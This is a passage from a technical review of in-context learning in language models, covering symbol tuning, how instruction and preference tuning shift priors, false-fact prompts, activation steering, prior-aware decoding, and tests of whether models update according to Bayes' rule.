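In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) suggest that a model can do well on a typical tuning prompt without using the examples, because the instruction and meaningful labels already define the task. They therefore trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 classification datasets, removing the instructions and replacing the labels so that only the examples showed what a label meant. The new labels came from a set of about 30,000 numbers, words and letter combinations, and each prompt contained 2 to 10 examples per class.

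They then tested the models on other datasets, with four examples per class. In the flipped-label test, they scored answers against the flipped labels, so higher accuracy means the models followed the prompt more, the reverse of Lu and colleagues' scoring. Symbol tuning raised accuracy by 26.5 points at 8 billion parameters, 33.7 at 62 billion and 34.0 at 540 billion, although the training had included no flipped labels. Average accuracy was still not significantly better than chance. The models clearly adopted the flipped labels on some datasets, but overall the training mostly stopped them from consistently giving the ordinary ones.

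The largest model's gains on flipped labels probably came more from a weaker prior than from better learning, because symbol tuning improved its accuracy by only 5.5 points with unrelated labels and no instructions. The two tests are only roughly comparable, since the flipped-label test left out datasets with more than two labels.

Symbol tuning could also make up for a large difference in size. When prompts contained instructions but arbitrary labels, the symbol-tuned 8B model scored 58.2%, against 57.0% for the ordinary 62B Flan-PaLM. The symbol-tuned 62B model scored 71.4%, against 70.7% for the ordinary 540B one. The tuning took only 4,000 steps, but it lowered the 8B model's score on prompts with ordinary labels by 6 to 7 points.

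In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary instruction tuning can also make models worse at adapting to examples when no labels are flipped. Their tasks included predicting a person's survey answers from their earlier answers. Across three model families, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On eight general tests of knowledge and ability, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons. The researchers suggest that tuning may create priors that are hard to override with examples, but they did not test this explanation.

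Their probability measurements also suggest overconfidence. On answers to the World Values Survey, the tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model was only 1.7 points less accurate than its base version, but its loss was 4.10, compared with 1.50 for the base version. A model can choose nearly the same answers while giving far too little probability to the alternatives. To counter this, Sorensen and colleagues trained base models on long series of varied answers from the same source. On new multiple-choice tasks, the resulting models had lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons, though their accuracy was usually about the same.

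### Tuning on strong-prior tasks

Training models to be helpful did not solve the Inverse Scaling Prize's strong-prior tasks. McKenzie and colleagues found a steeper decline on Resisting Correction in two series of tuned models. One was OpenAI's FeedME series, trained on text that people rated highly. The other was a series of Anthropic models trained to score well with a predictor of human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). At large sizes, models from these two series also had the highest loss on Prompt Injection.

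The two failures may have different causes. Raters probably rarely object when a model corrects a typo, so training on their preferences could make models more likely to correct text. On Prompt Injection, a model trained to obey requests may be more likely to obey the embedded one. The organisers also gave Anthropic's tuned models plain text instead of the dialogue format used in their training, which could have affected the results.

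Tuning may have helped on Pattern Match Suppression, the contest task with two alternating symbols. Among the larger models, only GPT-4, its RLHF version, and FeedME models got any examples right.

### Tuning and false facts

On prompts that contradict a known fact, the effect of tuning depends on how the developer does it. Fouilhé and colleagues compared tuned models with base models of the same size. The table gives the change in the share of memorised answers, in percentage points.

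| Tuned series | Capitals | Official languages | Book authors | All six kinds of fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −10.0 | −31.8 | −11.4 | −12.7 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct | +41.4 | +10.0 | +38.0 | +20.9 |
| Ministral-3 Reasoning | −13.8 | −18.1 | +4.5 | −5.0 |

The two Ministral-3 series come from the same developer and are compared with the same base models, yet tuning moved their average shares of memorised answers in opposite directions. Some changes on individual topics were much larger than the averages. On book authors, tuning lowered the share by 60 points in the 8B Qwen3 model and raised it by 62 in the 8B Ministral-3 Instruct model. Fouilhé and colleagues found no consistent relation between these changes and size. On capitals, though, Instruct tuning added 57 points at 3 billion parameters and only 22 at 14 billion, narrowing the gap between the small and large models by 34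 points.

All the models received plain text without the chat formatting normally used with tuned models. This kept the prompts identical, but it may have made the tuned models behave less like they do in ordinary use.

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) found a more uniform effect in three small models from different families. They presented each false fact either in a single sentence or in a longer supporting passage. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model followed the false fact.

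| Model | Sentence, base | Sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models sceptical of bare assertions, but that this scepticism nearly disappears when the false claim comes with support. Part of that contrast comes from using percentages, because the same shift in log-odds changes a percentage less near 100%. In log-odds, tuning lowered Llama's tendency to follow the sentence by 1.8 and the passage by 1.0, and Gemma's by 2.4 and 1.0. Qwen's drop was larger with the passage than with the sentence, because the base model had followed the passage every time. So tuning still reduced the models' tendency to follow the supported claim, but the passage provided enough evidence that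 they followed it anyway. A more negative b would produce much of this pattern.

Pandere and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that most affected the choice between context and memory. These heads were largely the same in the base and tuned versions, and most kept the same role. In the base Gemma model, suppressing five heads that push the model toward the context lowered the share of false answers by 83 percentage points. Tuning seems to have changed how strongly existing components act rather than creating new ones.

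In a larger comparison, *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters on about 66,000 false statements in 19 styles, from formal claims to sarcasm. A model counted as accepting a statement only if it affirmed the false fact and also denied the true one. Larger models and tuned models both tended to accept fewer of the statements. Comparing small base models with large tuned ones would therefore overstate the effect of size, because part of the difference would come from tuning.

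The content of the tuning data may explain why some recipes have the opposite effect. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) argues that standard instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer questions directly, encourages it to rely on memory. The paper proposes putting relevant information before the answer during training, so the model learns to use it. This agrees with the earlier T5 experiments, in which memorised answers became rarer when every fine-tuning passage contained the answer.

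### What fine-tuning changes in Bayesian terms

One common kind of preference tuning has a simple relation to the log-odds formula. It rewards preferred answers while penalising the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard solution, in which the ideal tuned model multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to one. A higher β means a weaker penalty. For two possible answers with rewards r₁ and r₂, this becomes

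log-odds after tuning = log-odds before tuning + β × (r₁ − r₂)

Suppose a model starts with even odds between two answers whose rewards differ by 0.2. With β at 5, the log-odds of the preferred answer rise by 1 and its probability reaches 73%. With β at 20, the log-odds rise by 4 and the probability reaches 98%. A slight preference in the training data can therefore become a near certainty. If the difference in rewards doesn't depend on the evidence in the prompt, tuning changes b but not γ.

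To test whether fine-tuning changes only the prior, Arora and colleagues returned to GINC, where text comes from five known processes. They fine-tuned small transformers on text from one process and fitted their formula again. Past a certain amount of training, the fitted prior switched abruptly to that process, and larger models needed more training before it switched. The same amount of fine-tuning could therefore leave a larger model closer to its pretrained prior, so a size trend among tuned models could partly reflect how far tuning had progressed. With enough fine-tuning, the models also gave less probability to text from the other four processes, even when one of those was the right process, so fine-tuning changed more than the prior.

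Preference tuning changed the models more. Arora and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts and raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. It made the models worse at predicting all five processes, including the favoured one. This can happen because DPO rewards a larger gap between the two probabilities, and the gap can grow while both fall. As training continued, the Bayesian formula and its non-Bayesian competitors all fitted the results less well. By contrast, Arora and colleagues found that instruction tuning in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lowered the prior of unwanted behaviour without making that behaviour harder to learn from examples.

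Dierking and colleagues studied the same question with instructions instead of examples. They trained models to prefer one side in everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours personal choice and one that favours the group. With supervised training, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions that gave no instruction. As training continued, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to. The same happened with DPO and RLHF, and a higher β made it worse in both.

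A large enough shift in b would make any fixed instruction fail, so this decline alone does not show that the models had become less responsive to evidence. Dierking and colleagues therefore asked them which answer expressed a given view, without asking them to adopt it. When a model failed to follow the instruction, it usually also failed this recognition test. It could have lost knowledge of the views, but a strong tendency to pick the trained answer could also cause both failures. Some models that could no longer pick the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words, which suggests that they had kept at least some knowledge of the views.

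Further training on only recognition questions restored much of the models' ability to follow instructions, but they mostly kept their new preference when given no instruction. A shift in b therefore cannot explain all of the loss of that ability.

### Changing the balance without retraining

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. To make the vector, Bigelow and colleagues subtract the average activations on neutral prompts from those on prompts that express a concept, such as a personality. They argue that the vector shifts the prior log-odds by an amount proportional to its strength m, which can be negative:

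log posterior odds = a × m + b + γN^(1−α)

where a measures how strongly the model responds to steering. The argument assumes that the model represents the concept as a direction in its activations and that its log-odds for the concept rise in a straight line along that direction. The crossover point becomes

N*(m) = [−(a × m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With the invented values used earlier (b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5), the model needs 16 examples without steering. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces this to about 7, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to about 28.

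For the tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities across five personality datasets. Results were similar for flipped labels on financial news. The effect of steering was close to linear only at moderate strengths, and steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini, another small model. The fit also cannot show that steering changes a prior in particular, because a fixed piece of evidence, such as an instruction that favours the concept, would add a constant to the log-odds in the same way.

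Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, change the final scores instead of the activations. They run the model once on the full prompt and once with the instruction removed, then combine the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities:

adjusted logits = L_full + s × (L_full − L_without)

The multiplier s controls the strength of the correction. Suppose the log-odds of the right answer are −3 without the instruction and −1.5 with it, so the instruction adds 1.5. Setting s to 1 adds another 1.5 and brings the log-odds to zero. Setting s to 2 brings them to +1.5, which raises the probability of the right answer from 18% without the correction to 82%. Prior-aware decoding therefore multiplies the effect of the instruction by 1 + s and, despite its name, leaves the prior unchanged.

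Douglas and colleagues tested eleven models on Redefine, Prompt Injection, Pattern Match Suppression and their own set of tasks. In their set, a model must vary a common sequence, for example by skipping a letter of the alphabet. Setting s to 2 improved results in 41 of the 44 combinations of model and task. The table gives the average probability of a correct answer, in percent, for some of these combinations.

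| Model | Redefine, ordinary | Redefine, s = 2 | Pattern, ordinary | Pattern, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 60.9 | 62.6 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 47.8 | 59.2 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.9 | 78.3 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 56.8 | 83.6 | 4.1 | 46.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.7 | 87.2 | 3.4 | 34.5 |

The instruction affected most of these models even when it was too weak to determine their answers. The larger Llama 2 model gained more than the smaller one on three of the four task sets. This is what one would expect if instructions have more effect on larger models, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The method cannot help when the instruction moves a model in the wrong direction, which may be why GPT-2 medium got worse at breaking patterns. Someone must also identify which part of the prompt is the instruction, and a high s amplifies errors in the logits.

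Reasoning before answering can also shift the balance, because the model's reasoning becomes part of the text it continues. This happened on some tasks in the 2025 rerun of the contest. Fouilhé and colleagues limited every answer to ten tokens, which left no room to reason, so their results for Ministral-3 Reasoning do not show how reasoning affects answers about false facts.

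## Do language models update as Bayes' rule requires?

Researchers can mean different things when they call in-context learning Bayesian. Some mean that a formula derived from Bayes' rule fits the learning curves. Others mean that a model's predictions obey the rule's constraints, or that the network represents beliefs internally. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a formula can fit the curves well even if the predictions violate those constraints and the network doesn't represent beliefs.

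### How well does the formula fit?

Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian law with a power law, a bounded power law and a logistic curve, none of which is derived from Bayes' rule. In the power law, a model's loss falls ever more slowly towards a minimum as the number of examples grows. The other two curves also level off when there are few examples. The researchers fitted all four to small transformers trained on GINC and to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models.

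The table gives each law's error as a percentage of the average probability in the data. For the "predicted" column, each law was fitted to the first 5% of every learning curve and scored on the rest. The last row is the full Bayesian law, before its parameters were cut.

| Law | Parameters on GINC | GINC, fitted | GINC, predicted | Real models, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15 | 2.74 | 6.21 | 16.75 |
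| Bounded power | 20 | 2.72 | 11.38 | 16.37 |
| Logistic | 20 | 2.68 | 8.14 | 15.99 |
| Bayesian | 16 | 2.79 | 4.93 | 16.28 |
| Bayesian, uncut | 31 | 2.69 | 18.20 | – |

The best argument for the Bayesian law is that it predicts well, because flexibility alone is less likely to produce good predictions than a close fit. Its predictive advantage remained when Arora and colleagues trained every GINC model for the same number of steps. But the unsimplified version of the law, which stays closest to the derivation, predicted worst of all, so the law's success comes partly from the simplification and not only from Bayes' rule.

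On the real models, most differences between the laws were not statistically significant, but the logistic curve fit slightly better than the Bayesian law, and that difference was significant. Error varied far more between models than between laws. The Bayesian law's error was 7% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 29% for Gemma with 2 billion. Its error also did not fall steadily with size. The Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 405 billion parameters had errors of 14%, 17%, 7% and 9%. Arora and colleagues decline to claim that language models are Bayesian learners, because the other laws fit equally well.

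Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicted probabilities with a correlation of 0.98 and crossover points with a correlation of 0.97. But the held-out data were steering strengths, so these results show how well the formula interpolates between fitted curves, not how well it predicts the effect of longer prompts or the behaviour of other models. Almost any S-shaped curve would also correlate highly with probabilities that climb from near zero to near one. For some personalities that the model already tended towards, its probabilities rose more sharply or levelled off earlier than the formula allows. The models all had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is too narrow a range to show the effect of size.

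### A forecast that should not drift

Bayes' rule also constrains predictions in ways that don't depend on fitting a curve. For example, people who update correctly cannot expect to change their minds in a particular direction, because they should already have made any change they could predict.

Take a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first. After h heads in n flips, Bayes' rule gives the next flip a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. After two heads and a tail, that is 3/5, or 60%. Now imagine the next flip. If it lands heads, the probability for the flip after that rises to 4/6, and if it lands tails, it falls to 3/6. The average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, so imagining a flip changes nothing on average. This is the martingale property:

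p(next flip is heads | flips so far) = p(flip k steps ahead is heads | flips so far)

A forecaster who started at 60% and moved to 80% after an imagined head and 50% after an imagined tail would average 68%, weighting each result by its probability. The average would be 8 points above the starting forecast without any new evidence.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a drug trial to explain why this matters. A company has results for 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to simulate the rest so that the company can decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model's predictions drift as it processes its own simulated patients, the company's decision will depend partly on results the model made up.

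In their main experiment, models saw 50 coin flips and continued the sequence. Over the next 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over the next 100, more models fell outside it. With 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. When the data were written descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed.

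Falck and colleagues also measured how uncertainty shrinks with more data. Four times as many coin flips should roughly halve the spread of a Bayesian's estimates. The spread shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and in GPT-3.5, which was also overconfident with few flips. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to the right rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The failures on long sequences only weakly support this, because small lapses accumulate. With a 1% chance of a lapse at each step, the chance of at least one is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues make this point themselves and therefore put more weight on short sequences.

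A more serious objection is that the martingale property, in this form, applies only to someone who believes the order of the data is irrelevant. A Bayesian who suspects that the coin might change partway through can give later flips a different probability of heads from the next one. Order matters in ordinary text, and also in the hidden Markov models that generate text in Xie and colleagues' theory. The failures therefore don't refute every Bayesian account. This defence gets weaker as data accumulate, though, because a hundred draws without any pattern should persuade a Bayesian that order doesn't matter.

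### Coin flips and short memories

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They first measured each model's prior by asking it for a coin flip in 50 different wordings, and every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated a different percentage of heads, the base models changed little and mostly still gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Example flips worked better. Three flips significantly improved the predictions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, although 100 did not bring them all the way to the right probability.

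To see how models update, Gupta and colleagues showed them 100 flips of a coin that favoured heads 75% of the time for the first half and 25% for the second. Ordinary Bayesian updating adds one to a running count of heads or tails after each flip. It fitted the models' predictions poorly, so they multiplied both counts by a forgetting factor before each addition. (They call the factor γ, but it has nothing to do with the evidence weight, so call it d.)

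heads count ← d × heads count + 1 if the flip is heads, + 0 if it is tails

The tails count follows the same rule. When d = 1, past flips keep their full weight, as in ordinary updating. With a smaller d, the total weight of all past flips cannot exceed 1/(1 − d). The best-fitting d was 0.88 for the base Llama 3.1 model, which amounts to a memory of about 8 flips. Across the eight models, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, or about 1.4 to 11 flips.

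Gupta and colleagues' own fits make it hard to accept their view that the models update soundly and err mainly because of poor priors. Some forgetting is sensible when a coin changes, but a memory of 8 flips is very short for a coin that changes once in 100 flips. The models also forget the prior. With d at 0.88, its weight falls to about 28% of the original after ten flips and to practically nothing after a hundred. A bad prior therefore can't explain the errors that remain after 100 flips, unless models forget much less when the coin stays the same. They may well do so, since Li and colleagues' models gave a list of 64 tosses the same weight as 20 to 53 new ones, which is too few but far more than 11.

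Size made little difference in Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models had much the same priors as smaller ones, and example flips helped them about equally. If anything, the 12-billion-parameter model did slightly worse. This does not rule out that larger models give more weight to evidence, because the score was the gap between the predicted and true probability of heads, and a model that moved further on each flip and overshot would also score badly. Coin flips may also be too easy to reveal an advantage, because even a very small model can detect that most of the recent words were "tails".

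### Updates that are too large

This kind of overshoot shows up clearly when researchers measure each update separately. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* did this with hypotheses about genes and drugs, and checked whether the size of the models' updates matched how often the hypotheses were true. If a finding doubles a model's odds on a hypothesis, hypotheses that get such a boost should have twice the odds of being true as hypotheses that started at the same probability and got no boost.

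The resulting slope is 1 when updates are the right size and below 1 when they are too large. Every model's slope was below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for Qwen3 answering without reasoning. When that model multiplied its odds by 10, it should have multiplied them by only 10^0.13, or about 1.35, judging by the outcomes. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better but still updated too much. The best slope was 0.89, for a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained to give accurate probabilities, and it was the only one statistically compatible with 1.

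Large updates can also be inconsistent with one another. If a supporting finding and a refuting one are independent, their combined effect on the log-odds should be the sum of their separate effects. In the untrained Qwen3 without reasoning, the combined effect was off by a factor of 5.7 in the odds, and the training reduced that factor to less than 1.3. One of the trained models also gave extra weight to early findings, whereas the coin-flip models favoured recent flips and Kossen and colleagues' models favoured recent labels. A single correction for order would therefore not work for all these models.

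The models' priors were poor in this study as well. Correcting them by telling the models to start from even odds improved calibration modestly but made the models worse at ranking true hypotheses above false ones.

### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, looked for signs of uncertainty inside models, because a good fit and coherent predictions don't reveal how a network arrives at its answers. They gave models up to eight labelled words, such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word, and calculated how uncertain an ideal Bayesian would be about the new word's label. They compared that figure with the model's own uncertainty and with the position of its internal state along the main direction of variation in its last layer.

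| Model | Parameters | Error in uncertainty (bits) | Correlation of main direction with ideal uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M | 0.44 | about 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 0.36 | about 0.65 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7B | 0.31 | about 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16B | 0.59 | 0.03 |

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin. Among the first four models, the error fell as size increased, although each model came from a different developer. The largest model did worst, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to an attention mechanism that compresses what it stores about earlier tokens.

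Their ideal observer is an odd standard, however. It has no information about whether "sad" is a positive word, and it treats the labels as 90% reliable although only 70% of them matched the words' real meaning. A model that has learned what "sad" means should make different predictions. The observer also uses only the number of labels of each kind, so shuffling the labels among the words should not affect it. When Agarwal and colleagues shuffled them, the models mostly stopped moving along the main direction, so the models were evidently using the pairing of words and labels.

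To test whether the model relies on the direction, the researchers erased it from five layers of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The direction's correlation with the model's own uncertainty fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the accuracy of that uncertainty changed by less than 1%. They conclude that the direction is a by-product of inference rather than its mechanism. That seems right for this direction, but the original correlation of 0.27 was weak, and a better representation of uncertainty could exist elsewhere in the network. They did not repeat the test on a larger model.

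Kowalyshyn and colleagues changed a model's behaviour more successfully by transplanting activations in Llama 3.1 between prompts about a ring of words and prompts about a grid of words. The transplants affected even pairs of words that never appeared together in the receiving prompt, which they take as evidence against copying. But those pairs could have appeared in the prompt that supplied the activations, and the model could have copied them from there. The effect on such pairs was strong at layer 30 of 32, where the activations probably contain little except the finished prediction. A cleaner test would use pairs that appear in neither prompt.

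A second intervention gives better evidence. Kowalyshyn and colleagues averaged the activations over many grid prompts, subtracted the average over ring prompts, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations on new ring prompts. This moved the predictions 45% of the way towards those for a grid. Subtracting the difference moved them the other way, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. An average over many prompts can't contain an answer copied from any one of them, so the model must represent something about the arrangement as a whole. The same vector had much less effect on particular pairs that the ring prompt lacked, which suggests that the model copies much of the detail from the prompt.

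If the activations come to mirror the arrangement, words that are neighbours in it should move closer together, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues' index of distance should fall. Instead, it rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the prompt grew, though the change is smaller than the margin of error. They also cite a 2026 blog post by Arditi, who identified the attention heads that do the copying in this model and argues that they fully explain its improvement on the task.

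### Would copying produce the same curves?

For coin flips, copying and Bayesian updating can give identical predictions. Suppose a procedure lists all the flips so far, adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, and repeats an item picked at random from the list. After two heads and a tail, three of the five items are heads, so it produces heads 60% of the time. After h heads in n flips, the probability of heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is the Bayesian formula. The procedure therefore passes the martingale test, and no experiment based only on predictions could distinguish it from Bayesian updating. Even the forgetful updating that Gupta and colleagues fitted passes the test, although it makes the order of the flips matter, so passing is less informative than failing.

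Copying can also imitate the curves for flipped labels, provided the model copies from similar reviews and not at random. Suppose that a model finds earlier reviews like the new one and repeats their labels, and that its pretraining acts like a stock of s reviews with ordinary labels. After N flipped examples, the odds of the flipped label are N/s. If the model favours the leading answer by raising these odds to a power a, the log-odds become

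log-odds = a × log(N/s) = a × log N − a × log s

The table compares this curve (s = 16, a = 2.5) with the log-odds formula used earlier (b = −6, γ = 1.5, α = 0.5).

| Flipped examples | Log-odds formula | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 9 | 18% | 19% |
| 16 | 50% | 50% |
| 25 | 82% | 75% |
| 36 | 95% | 88% |
| 64 | 99.8% | 97% |

The curves never differ by more than about 7 points. They would be hard to tell apart in an experiment with 100 test questions at each length, where the standard error can reach 5 points.

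The copying formula also offers a simpler explanation of the two size trends. Raising a makes the first term larger and the second more negative, so a model that differs only in being more decisive would seem to have both a stronger prior and a higher evidence weight. It would follow the prompt less than other models when N is below s, and more when N is above s. The same happens in the log-odds formula if b and γ grow with size by the same factor.

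Models of different sizes must differ in more than decisiveness. If that were the only difference, they would all reach even odds after the same number of examples. But in Jerry Wei and colleagues' experiments, small models mostly kept the ordinary labels after 32 flipped examples, while some large ones abandoned them. The other difference may be in the prior or in the ability to match a review with similar ones.

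### What b and γ still measure

The prior log-odds measure the model's preference before it sees any evidence, so they mean the same thing whether the model then infers, copies or does both. The wording of the question affects the measurement, so averaging over many wordings, as Gupta and colleagues did, is a sensible precaution. But a rough fit to Bayes' rule does not justify treating b as a well-founded estimate of how often something occurred in the training text. The universal preference for heads is unlikely to reflect how real coins fall.

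The evidence weight γ measures how far a prompt moves a model, not whether the model moves the right amount. An untrained Qwen3 that moves several times as far as it should therefore has a high γ. If γ rises with size, larger models respond more to their prompts, but only a separate comparison with the truth can show whether they also reason better. Because γ also depends on the format and order of the examples, comparisons between sizes are most reliable when every model gets identical prompts in several random orders.

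Forgetting can remove the crossover point altogether. Suppose each new example multiplies the weight of older ones by a factor d, while the pretrained prior stays in place. The evidence can then never exceed γ/(1 − d). With γ = 0.5 and d = 0.88, the limit is about 4.2, so a model with b = −6 would keep its ordinary answer however many examples it got. The formula with N^(1−α) has no such limit and always predicts an eventual switch. Forgetting might partly explain why Kossen and colleagues saw confidence in flipped labels level off, and it is a reason not to extrapolate a crossover point far beyond the longest prompt tested.

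The fitted evidence weight γ may also reflect different processes in models of different sizes. When a prompt stated that the capital of Poland is not London, the smallest Pythia model still preferred "London" almost every time, while the largest usually did not. In the small model, γ would mostly measure a tendency to repeat words, while in the large one it would partly measure a response to the sentence's meaning. Comparing γ across sizes therefore requires a control like the negated sentence, where copying and comprehension lead to opposite answers.
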